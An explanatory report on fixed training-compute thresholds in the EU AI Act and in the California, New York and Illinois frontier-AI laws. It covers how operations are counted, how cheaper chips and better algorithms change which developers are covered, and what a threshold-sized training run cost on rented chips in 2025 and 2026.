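# How Cheaper Compute and Better Algorithms Change Who Is Covered by a Fixed Training-Compute Threshold

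## What is a training-compute threshold, and whom does it cover?

A training-compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations that lawmakers use to identify the artificial-intelligence models they want to watch most closely. A developer who uses more operations than that to train a model takes on extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities or reporting accidents. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 operations. California, New York and Illinois have since chosen 10^26, ten times as many. All four thresholds are fixed, meaning they stay the same until someone amends them.

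More developers can reach a fixed threshold over time, because better chips let a dollar buy more computation and training budgets have grown. Training methods also improve, so a developer can build a model of a given ability with fewer operations than before, perhaps without reaching the threshold.

### Counting operations

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, mostly multiplying and adding numbers with fractional parts. A single multiplication or addition of this kind is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs used in training.

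The total is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of operations a chip performs each second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the difference with Nvidia's A100, which has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. One A100 running at that speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Reaching the EU threshold would take about 53,000 A100s running at top speed for a week, or fewer running for longer.

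The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a hardware formula for training compute, which multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed, and their utilisation. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the run achieves, and the formula includes it because training runs never keep every chip at top speed.

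A developer who knows the model's design can skip the hardware. For a dense language model, one in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 comes from adding the two parts of a training step. Running a token forward through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working backward to find how each parameter should change takes roughly twice that, or another 4 FLOP.

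Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text would take an estimated 6 × (10^11) × (1.7 × 10^13), or about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU threshold. On 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each running at half its peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, the run would last about 24 days. A model with three times the parameters and three times the text would need nine times the compute, about 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP, still slightly under the American threshold.

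### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers worry about what a model can do, but nobody can measure that before the model exists. Training compute can be estimated much earlier, because developers reserve chips months ahead. According to the recitals of the EU law, a company can know whether it will cross the threshold before training finishes, because training takes planning and an upfront allocation of computing resources. Training compute is also easy to calculate, and an outsider, such as the cloud company renting out the chips, can check the figure without seeing the model's design.

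Training compute is statistically linked to capability. Researchers have found that the more compute is used to train a model, the lower its error in predicting text tends to be, a pattern described by scaling laws, and models with lower error tend to be more capable. Heim and Koessler add that this makes compute thresholds hard to game, since a developer who cuts compute to stay under one will generally end up with a weaker model. They also note that training costs rise with compute, so a high threshold exempts small companies and covers those that can afford to comply.

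They describe compute as a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. Some models above a threshold will be harmless and some below it dangerous, and better algorithms slowly weaken the link between training FLOP and ability. They therefore advise treating a threshold as a first filter that brings a model to a regulator's attention, and using tests of the model itself to decide which safeguards it needs. Their paper answers a critique by Hooker, who doubted that compute tracks risk well and warned that thresholds might quickly become obsolete. Both sides expect a fixed threshold to become a worse marker of what it was meant to identify, but they disagree about how useful it is in the meantime.

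### The four laws

The EU's AI Act defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Article 51 presumes that such a model has "high impact capabilities" if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which places it in the class of models with systemic risk. The same article lets the Commission amend this threshold.

The three American state laws define a frontier model by its training compute, with no presumption for a developer to contest. A foundation model (roughly equivalent to the EU's general-purpose model) is a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three laws and finds their threshold definitions materially identical. All three states place heavier duties on developers that,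 together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The 10^26 figure had already appeared in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since rescinded. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, a more recent order from the Trump administration sets up a voluntary regime, names no compute figure, and lets the director of the National Security Agency choose the models.

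| Law | Threshold | Duties above it | Extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No revenue test | 2 August 2025 |
| California, Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) | 10^26 | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Publish a safety framework and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | 1 January 2026 |
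| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | As in California, with 72 hours to report an incident | As in California, plus a disclosure statement every two years | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act (SB 315) | 10^26 | As in New York | As in New York, with a yearly disclosure statement and an annual independent audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |

Summaries of an earlier version of New York's law still circulate. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original combined the 10^26 threshold with a second condition, computing costs above $100 million. The original also covered models produced by distillation, which means training a smaller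 model on the outputs of a larger one. An analysis on Mondaq from before the rewrite predicted that both provisions would remain.

The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines a frontier model by the 10^26 operations alone and does not mention distillation. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. A company that distils a capable small model with, say, 10^24 operations is therefore outside the New York law, though the earlier wording might have covered it.

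The European Commission sets an indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models that generate language, or images or video from text. Models between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP are subject to documentation and copyright duties, and the systemic-risk duties in the table apply only above 10^25. Some accounts, including the Mondaq summary of the Illinois law, mistakenly give 10^25 as the EU's threshold for general-purpose models.

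### What goes into the total

Applying a training-compute threshold requires a rule for which operations count. Under the EU's guidelines, the count is cumulative, and a provider should include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This covers both pre-training, the long initial run, and fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts the model afterwards. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission says it will follow them in enforcement.

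The compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, also counts unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes compute used for output that is later discarded. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all 100 to choose the 10.

When the European Commission counts a model's training compute, it leaves out compute used for safety testing, for failed experiments from which the staff only learned something, and for generating synthetic data that anyone can download. It also leaves out the training of the parent model in distillation. A distilled model's total therefore includes the compute used to generate the parent's private outputs for it, but not the far larger amount used to train the parent.

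Providers may estimate training compute by any method they judge accurate to within 30 per cent. They should make the estimate before pre-training starts, notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold, and keep tracking the total if the first estimate is below it. Any compute the same provider later uses to modify the model counts toward the same total, even after release.

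The state laws count compute similarly but are much less detailed. New York and Illinois include compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. Neither statute mentions synthetic data, so it is unclear whether the compute used to generate it counts toward the total.

Heim and Koessler had advised against this approach and wanted to count only pre-training compute. They argued that scaling laws describe pre-training and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent to the total, or up to about 14 per cent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Those figures are from 2024, and the argument weakens as developers put more compute into reinforcement learning. They also cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training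 compute. If a small amount of extra compute can add that much ability, a total that includes it will still barely reflect the gain.

### Building on someone else's model

Most companies that work with AI adapt an existing large model rather than train one from scratch. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the cutoff is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that uses 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to adapt it stays below that cutoff, although training its own model with the same amount of compute would put it over the EU threshold.

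If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold for its modification becomes a third of the relevant legal threshold: about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model carries systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP otherwise. A company that exceeds this threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the full systemic-risk duties for its version. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are this large now and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

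A company can also cross the EU threshold by building on an existing model, because under the guidelines its total includes the compute used to train any existing weights (trained parameters) it starts from. Someone who adds 4 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10^24 has passed the one-third bar and would seem to hold a model of 1.3 × 10^25.

New York places the duty on a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model and who has used or intends to use the necessary compute. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has similar wording. On a natural reading, a company does not become a frontier developer by lightly fine-tuning another firm's frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), another law-firm note, states explicitly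 that the New York law does not cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models. No state has set out a test like the EU's one-third test, so it is less clear whether a company that heavily retrains another firm's frontier model is covered.

### Three different counts

The number affected by a threshold can mean the number of models above it, the number of developers who have trained such a model, or the number of developers whom the law binds in a particular place, and these numbers can differ greatly.

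Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue has trained four models, at 2 × 10^25, 5 × 10^25, 1.5 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and sells them worldwide. A start-up with $50 million in revenue has trained one model, at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and offers it only in Asia under terms that clearly rule out use in the EU. All five models exceed the EU threshold, but the AI Act binds only the larger company. Three of them, including the start-up's, also exceed the American threshold, but New York's law again binds only the larger company.

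In that example, coverage depends mostly on geography. The EU duties apply to whoever places a model on the Union market, wherever they are based. An upstream developer can avoid those duties by clearly excluding the Union, and a customer that brings the model in anyway then becomes the provider. New York's law covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, but it exempts accredited universities there when they do academic research. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* observes that California's law has no such express limit and may apply beyond the state's borders. The start-up might therefore need legal advice about California even though New York's law does not cover it.

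Under the EU's presumption, the number of models above the threshold can also differ from the number subject to the systemic-risk duties. A provider whose model is above 10^25 FLOP may try to show that it does not match the most advanced models. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the duties apply while the European Commission decides. The provider cannot rely on safeguards already in place, because the Commission regards them as a response to the risk, not as evidence of its absence. If the provider succeeds, the duties no longer apply, although the model remains above the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP that has equivalent capabilities or impact, which makes it subject to the duties.

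A model or developer is *covered* when it is above the threshold and therefore subject to the rule. The start-up's model is above 10^25 FLOP but is not covered in the EU. A model below the threshold that the Commission designates is regulated but not covered. Outside estimates of training compute can be used to count, at least roughly, the models above the threshold and their developers. Counting covered developers also requires knowing where each company sells, on what terms, and what a regulator has decided about its models.

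## Why do cheaper hardware and better algorithms act differently on a fixed threshold?

Cheaper hardware changes who can cross a fixed threshold, while better algorithms change the capability of a model at the threshold. Two formulas show how each trend has its effect.

### From dollars to operations, and from operations to capability

The amount of training compute a developer gets for its money is

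training compute = money spent × price-performance × utilisation.

Price-performance is the amount of computation a dollar buys when chips run at peak speed. Suppose a developer rents Nvidia H100 chips for $1.80 an hour, a price Heim and Koessler use but call rather optimistic. At its peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, one H100 performs about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a dollar buys about 2 × 10^18 FLOP. At 50 per cent utilisation, the developer gets about 10^18 FLOP per dollar and can reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP for $10 million. If the rental price halved, it would take $5 million. These estimates exclude the cost of staff and any experiments before the final run.

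This is the European Commission's hardware formula with a budget as the starting point. Dividing the budget by the price per chip-hour gives the number of chip-hours, and the rest of the calculation is the same. Hardware prices therefore directly affect the amount of training compute counted under the law.

Algorithms enter through a different formula:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency.

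Algorithmic efficiency is the capability obtained per FLOP, relative to a base year. Effective compute is the amount of training compute needed to get an equally good model with the base year's methods. If developers now need only a quarter of the base year's compute to reach a given capability, algorithmic efficiency has risen to 4, and a run of 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Hernandez and Brown used the idea in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) to compare the compute used for 2018 models with the compute needed to scale up 2012 models to the same level.

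Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, derive the multiplier from a scaling law. They start from the equation

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the model's error in predicting text, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. They then assume that better methods make each parameter and each token more useful every year. In year Y, a model with N parameters performs like a base-year model with N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) parameters, where Y₀ is the base year and a is the yearly rate of improvement. Tokens get a similar factor with their own rate, b. Since training compute is about 6ND, effective compute is about

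6ND × e^((a + b)(Y − Y₀)).

The exponential factor is the algorithmic efficiency. The law counts only the 6ND.

The law's compute threshold doesn't count gains from better algorithms, which can be large. In a rough extrapolation, Ho and colleagues estimate that training compute grew about a million-fold from 2014 to 2023 and that better algorithms made it a further 22,000 times as effective, for a combined gain of about 22 billion-fold. They warn that no pair of models in their data directly shows a 22,000-fold gain.

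Some software improvements have the same effect as cheaper chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Flash Attention, a way of organising a language model's arithmetic so that chips spend less time moving data. It shortens a training run without changing the number of FLOP, so a developer who adopts it gets more training compute for the same money. In what follows, "better algorithms" means those that reduce the FLOP needed for a given capability.

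### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, combine the two steps in a simple model. A developer invests i dollars and gets a compute budget of b operations, which yields a model with performance p:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i)).

The function f_h represents the price-performance of hardware, and f_a represents algorithmic efficiency. Both improve over time, so a given investment buys more compute (b), and a given amount of compute yields higher performance (p). Performance here means a directly measurable quantity, such as error on test data. It is distinct from capabilities, the problems a model can solve in the real world, which may appear abruptly as performance gradually improves.

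Any improvement in hardware or algorithms has two effects at once. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can afford it. Training a program to classify images from ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that a given investment yields a better model.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a company that spends heavily to advance the frontier, a smaller company, and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with some capability X. As efficiency improves, the large company can train one first, then the smaller company, and eventually the individual. But the large company has kept improving, and by then it may have models with capabilities that nobody else can match. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation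 of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz use the term "critical period" for the time between the first developer's discovery of a capability and its spread to others, when governments can prepare.

In this story it makes no difference whether the improvement comes from hardware or from algorithms. If a tenfold gain in either has the same effect on p, the same actors get the same capability at the same time. It does make a difference to a law that sets its threshold on b, the quantity in the middle. Rearranging the formula for training compute gives the cost of crossing:

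cost of a run at the threshold = threshold ÷ (price-performance × utilisation).

The cost of training a model at the threshold depends on the price of hardware but not on algorithmic efficiency. The model's effective compute is the threshold multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so it does not depend on the price of hardware. Both trends produce an access effect, meaning that more developers can afford a given capability. When hardware gets cheaper, the developers who can newly afford the capability of a model at the threshold can also afford to cross the threshold. Better algorithms instead let developers reach that capability with fewer operations than the threshold.

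Training with low-precision numbers, which have fewer digits, required changes to both chips and training methods, but it affects a compute threshold in the same way as cheaper hardware. Chips can perform more operations per second on these numbers, and Pilz and colleagues report that hardware support for them raised price-performance by up to a factor of ten. The wording used by the EU and the American states doesn't specify how precise the numbers must be, so a low-precision operation counts as much as any other.

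### What each trend means for risk

Heim and Koessler use this difference to work out how a regulator should respond. When compute gets cheaper, more developers can afford a training run at the threshold, so more of them take on the legal duties and the regulator has more developers to oversee. A given amount of compute still produces the same model, though, so a model at the threshold is as risky as before. Heim and Koessler point out that if a regulator raised the threshold to spare smaller companies the paperwork, it would be accepting more risk, because models that used to be covered would no longer be.

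Their claim is about the risk from each model. The total risk may well be higher if fifty developers can train a model at the threshold where five could before, because there are more chances for one of them to be careless or malicious.

Better algorithms change the level of capability that a fixed threshold corresponds to. Each year, models trained with 10^25 FLOP are more capable than before, and reaching a given capability takes less compute. Lowering the threshold in step with algorithmic efficiency would keep it at the same level of capability. Heim and Koessler treat that rate as an upper limit on how fast the threshold should fall, because the risk from a given capability can also change. For example, society may get better at handling such models, or the models may help defenders against cyberattacks more than they help attackers.

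They also see an argument for raising the threshold, so they conclude that algorithmic progress may pose a dilemma. As algorithms improve, more actors can reach a given capability, including start-ups and academics, and regulating all of them would be a heavy burden for both them and the regulator. A fixed threshold does not create this burden, because an algorithm that saves FLOP does not push anyone over it. The burden arises when the regulator lowers the threshold to follow capability and so reaches developers with smaller and smaller budgets.

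Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary in light of developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Heim and Koessler find the reference to hardware ambiguous and suspect a misunderstanding. If it means cheaper computation, it is a reason to reconsider how many developers the rule should cover, but not a reason to think that models at the threshold have become more dangerous. The article does not specify whether either development should raise or lower the threshold, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the article contains no formula for adjusting it automatically.

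### Ten developers

An invented example shows how differently the two trends can affect the number of developers covered. Ten developers have maximum budgets for a training run that double from $1 million to $512 million. A run at the threshold costs $100 million, and the law applies to any developer that crosses it. The three with budgets of $128 million or more can afford to do so.

If the price of compute halves, a run at the threshold costs $50 million, so the developer with $64 million can also cross it, bringing the total to four. If every budget also grows eightfold, the developer who started with $8 million has $64 million, and seven of the ten can cross. Each developer can now afford sixteen times as much compute as at the start, which is four doublings. Each doubling adds one developer because each budget in the example is twice the one before it.

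Suppose instead that prices and budgets stay at their starting levels and only algorithms improve, by a factor of eight. A training run at the threshold still costs $100 million, so three developers can cross it. But a model as capable as those that used to require a run at the threshold now costs $12.5 million to train. Six developers can afford that, and the three with budgets of $16 million, $32 million and $64 million can do it without being covered.

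An eightfold fall in the price of compute would have let the same six developers afford the same capability. All six would then have had to cross the threshold to get it.

| What changes from the start | Cost of a run at the threshold | Cost of the old threshold's capability | Developers who can cross | Developers who can reach that capability | Of these, unable to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
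| Nothing | $100 million | $100 million | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Price halves | $50 million | $50 million | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Price halves, budgets grow eightfold | $50 million | $50 million | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Price falls to an eighth | $12.5 million | $12.5 million | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Algorithms improve eightfold | $100 million | $12.5 million | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Price halves, budgets and algorithms both grow eightfold | $50 million | $6.25 million | 7 | 10 | 3 |

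The last row is closest to real life, where these changes happen together. In that row, the law covers more than twice as many developers as at the start, and three developers it doesn't cover have the capability that once corresponded to the threshold.

The performance effect also appears in the algorithms-only case. A run exactly at the unchanged threshold now produces a model that would have cost $800 million with the old methods. That is more than any of the ten developers could spend, so the model is more capable than any they could have built at the start. The developer with $512 million can still train a model with about five times the threshold's compute, but that model's effective compute is now about 41 times the threshold.

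Moving the threshold also involves tradeoffs in this example. To keep up with the eightfold gain in algorithms, a regulator would have to cut the threshold to an eighth, which would cover six developers, including one with a budget of $16 million. After another eightfold gain, it would have to cover nine, including one with a budget of $2 million. If prices instead halved and budgets grew eightfold, raising the threshold sixteenfold would bring the number of developers who can cross it back down to three, but four others could then train models as capable as those at the old threshold without being covered.

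### What the example assumes

The example assumes that every developer has the same algorithms. Pilz and colleagues make the same assumption in the basic version of their model but later relax it. Leading developers can hire the best researchers and increasingly keep their discoveries to themselves. OpenAI published details of the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Methods kept secret spread through leaks, employees who change jobs, or independent discovery. If the three largest developers in the example kept the eightfold improvement to themselves, their own models would improve, but no uncovered developer could reach the capability that the threshold originally corresponded to.

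Hardware prices can differ between developers too. Google, Meta and Amazon design some of their own chips, and Pilz and colleagues think the companies' internal teams probably pay less for them than outside customers do. If the developer with $64 million could get compute at half the market price, it could cross the threshold from the start.

The example also uses an algorithmic gain of eight for runs of every size, but Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that the gain varies with size. They compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target for prediction error and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They conclude that developers with large compute budgets have gained more from new algorithms than small developers. Their models had fewer than 30 million parameters,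 so applying the result to runs near a legal threshold requires a very long extrapolation.

The number of uncovered developers who can reach the old capability depends on the gain at the threshold's level of capability. If that gain were fourfold, the old capability would cost $25 million, and two uncovered developers could reach it instead of three. A figure measured on much smaller models could therefore give the wrong count. Ho and colleagues caution that their results are not compelling evidence that very small models can match much larger ones.

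*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, raises the possibility that algorithmic progress cuts the cost of existing capabilities faster than it extends what the best models can do. The access effect would then be stronger than the performance effect, and smaller developers below the threshold would gain on the leaders. Effective compute cannot represent this difference because it reduces all algorithmic progress to a single multiplier.

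The example assumes that everyone has enough training data. A developer short of text could still cross the threshold by training a bigger model or training on the same text repeatedly, but its model would probably be weaker than the formula for effective compute suggests. A shortage of data would therefore affect how well the threshold indicates capability more than who can cross it. Pilz and colleagues note that better algorithms can also reduce the amount of data a model needs.

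It also assumes that developers use only the models they train themselves. They can also pay to use someone else's, or download one whose parameters its developer has released, as Meta did with Llama 2. If one of the three largest developers in the example released the parameters of a model at the threshold, the other seven would have its capability at once, without training anything themselves or any change in prices or algorithms.

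Finally, the example assumes that developers spend as much as they can, whereas a real developer might use a better algorithm to save money. It also assumes that all budgets grow at the same rate. According to Pilz and colleagues, spending has grown mainly among the largest investors. If just the top three budgets had grown eightfold when the price halved, four developers could have crossed the threshold instead of seven, and those three would have trained much larger models.

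## How fast is the price of a training run at the threshold falling?

The amount of computation a dollar buys in new AI chips has risen by roughly 30 to 50 per cent a year. At that pace, the price of a run at either threshold falls tenfold in about six to nine years. But chip rents rose in 2026, so reaching 10^25 FLOP on rented chips now costs more than it did a year earlier.

### The trend in chip prices

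*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a forecast by the research organisation Epoch AI, assumes that price-performance, or performance per dollar, grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. The leading chips become about 1.4 times faster each year, while their price changes by a factor of 1.0 to 1.2. Dividing 1.4 by 1.1, the middle of that range, gives about 1.3. Earlier research that Epoch cites found that price-performance doubled every 2.1 years, which is a factor of about 1.4 a year.

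A newer Epoch AI analysis covers the chips companies bought from 2023 to 2025, weighted by how much they spent on each. After inflation, performance per dollar grew about 49 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. Growth was only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, while Nvidia's H100 dominated spending, and then roughly 100 per cent a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. The 49 per cent estimate therefore depends heavily on one change of chip generation.

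A comparison over a longer period gives a similar rate, though it uses only two chips. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance. Its performance per dollar is therefore about 37 times higher, which means it grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year over nine years.

If the price falls by a factor of 1.3 each year, a tenfold fall takes almost nine years. At a factor of 1.4 it takes about seven years, and at 1.49 just under six. After a tenfold fall, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost what a run of 10^25 FLOP costs now.

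### What the trend leaves out

Epoch's newer analysis measures performance in bit-operations, the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 can perform 990 × 10^12 operations a second on 16-bit numbers or 1,979 × 10^12 on 8-bit numbers, which is about the same number of bit-operations. The laws count operations regardless of precision, so a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training could get up to twice as many FLOP that count toward the threshold from the same chip, while Epoch's measure would not change. Developers can halve the number of bits only a few times before reaching one.

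Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) is based on peak speeds for 32-bit numbers, but modern training typically uses lower precision. Its figures therefore understate how much computation a developer can buy for a dollar.

All these measures also use peak speed, but Epoch's forecast assumes, based on past models, that real runs achieve 20 to 60 per cent of it. A developer at the bottom of that range pays three times as much per FLOP as one at the top, a gap equal to three or four years of progress in chips.

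The price of a chip excludes much of what a developer needs to use it. Epoch's newer analysis puts the 2025 price of an H100 at $26,000, without the server. Epoch's earlier forecast uses $24,000 to $48,000 per H100, including the server and networking. Neither figure includes electricity, cooling or the building, and those costs don't necessarily fall as chips improve.

Performance per dollar also varies widely around the average, depending on the buyer. Google's TPU v6e gives about 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, compared with 2.3 times for Nvidia's GB300. But Epoch prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin.

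### From chip-hours to dollars

An H100 running at 40 per cent utilisation performs

990 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.43 × 10^18 FLOP an hour.

At that rate, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours. Assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour, a training run costs about $14 million at the EU threshold and $140 million at the American one. The earlier estimate of $10 million for the EU threshold was based on slightly cheaper chips and 50 per cent utilisation. Across Epoch's range for utilisation, a run at the EU threshold costs between about $9 million and $28 million.

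The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published figures for a real run that allow a check. It used 2.788 million GPU-hours to train DeepSeek-V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with the same peak speed for this kind of arithmetic but slower connections between chips. The model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only those 37 billion parameters, the usual formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold.

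DeepSeek therefore got about 33 per cent of the chips' 16-bit peak, although it did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. At the same efficiency, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 8.5 million chip-hours and cost $17 million at $2 per chip-hour. By this standard, the estimate of $14 million is slightly low.

### Renting, buying and owning

A developer needs about 2,900 H100s to finish a run of 7 million chip-hours in 100 days, which Epoch takes as the typical length of the largest runs. Buying the chips, along with servers and networking, costs $70 million to $140 million at Epoch's prices, five to ten times as much as renting them for the run.

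The developer still owns the chips afterwards, so most of that money is not a cost of this run. Spreading the purchase price over the hardware's life is called amortising it. If the hardware loses 36 per cent of its value each year, as Epoch assumes, and runs constantly, the run's share of the first year's loss is about $7 million to $14 million. If the owner instead spreads the price evenly over six years, the run's share is $3 million to $6 million.

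Electricity adds little to the price of the run. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts and power costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the whole run uses about $800,000 of electricity.

An owner can train at the threshold for less than a renter, but only after raising far more money. A renter may also have to pay for more time than the run needs. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by a semiconductor research firm that also helps AI companies find chips to rent, reports that most large specialist cloud companies prefer contracts of at least a year. Renting 2,900 H100s for a year at the March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour would cost about $60 million, of which the run would use only $16 million. The developer could use the remaining time for experiments or other models, or sublet the chips, as some renters have done.

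Developers who can tolerate interruptions can rent chips more cheaply. Nebius, a specialist cloud company, lists H100s in its *AI Cloud pricing* from $0.79 an hour if it can take them back when it needs them. However, the price can change every 15 minutes, and a run on thousands of linked chips is hard to keep going when some of them may be taken away.

### Chip rents in 2025 and 2026

Until late 2025, GPU rental prices fell about as fast as expected from the trend in chip prices. According to the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, a one-year contract for an H100 cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025. The middle of the range fell by about 21 per cent a year, so a dollar bought 1.26 times as much computation each year.

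H100 rental prices rose from a midpoint of $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, back to their level in spring 2024, although many in the industry had expected them to fall further as Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis found no H100s available on demand from February onward. Its broader index, which also includes cloud companies' advertised prices, stayed near $2.80 throughout. SemiAnalysis warns that advertised prices often lag the contract market, so someone watching only that broader index would have missed the rise.

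Rents kept rising after January 2026, by 160 per cent for Nvidia's H200, 120 per cent for its B200 and 35 per cent for the H100, according to an analysis by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The data came from Ornn, a platform for trading computing power. Renting an H100 there cost $3.28 an hour on 7 September, and a B200 cost $6.75, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The H100 price had risen 22 per cent in a month and had swung between about $2.50 and more than $3 in that time, so a single day's price is only a rough guide.

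On 1 October Nebius raised its on-demand prices by 17 to 21 per cent, to $4.50 for an H100 and $9.50 for a B300, which is from the later Blackwell Ultra series, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). On an index run by Liquid Compute, a start-up building an exchange for computing capacity, the B300's price rose from $4.55 in late November 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026, then fell to $7.19 in late November, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026).

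Nvidia described the same pattern to investors in November. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said customers renewing multi-year rentals of H100-generation chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. She also said that B300 rents had risen more than 60 per cent since the chip's introduction. Nvidia benefits when investors believe its chips hold their value, but her B300 figure fits the Liquid Compute index.

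The table shows the cost of a run at these rental prices, again at 40 per cent utilisation. The calculation uses a 16-bit peak speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s for both the B200 and the B300, so either chip needs about 3.1 million hours to perform 10^25 FLOP.

| Chip and type of price | Date | Rent per hour | Cost of 10^25 FLOP | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | October 2025 | $1.70 | $12 million | $119 million |
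| H100, one-year contract | March 2026 | $2.35 | $16 million | $165 million |
| H100, Ornn | September 2026 | $3.28 | $23 million | $230 million |
| B200, Ornn | September 2026 | $6.75 | $21 million | $208 million |
| B300, Liquid Compute index | November 2025 | $4.55 | $14 million | $140 million |
| B300, Liquid Compute index | November 2026 | $7.19 | $22 million | $222 million |
| H100, Nebius on-demand price | October 2026 | $4.50 | $32 million | $316 million |
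| B300, Nebius on-demand price | October 2026 | $9.50 | $29 million | $293 million |

These prices come from different markets, so it is safest to compare rows with the same source. On the Liquid Compute index, the cost of a threshold run on B300s rose by 58 per cent in a year. At Epoch's rate of 1.3 times a year, progress in chips would take about 21 months to cancel out that rise.

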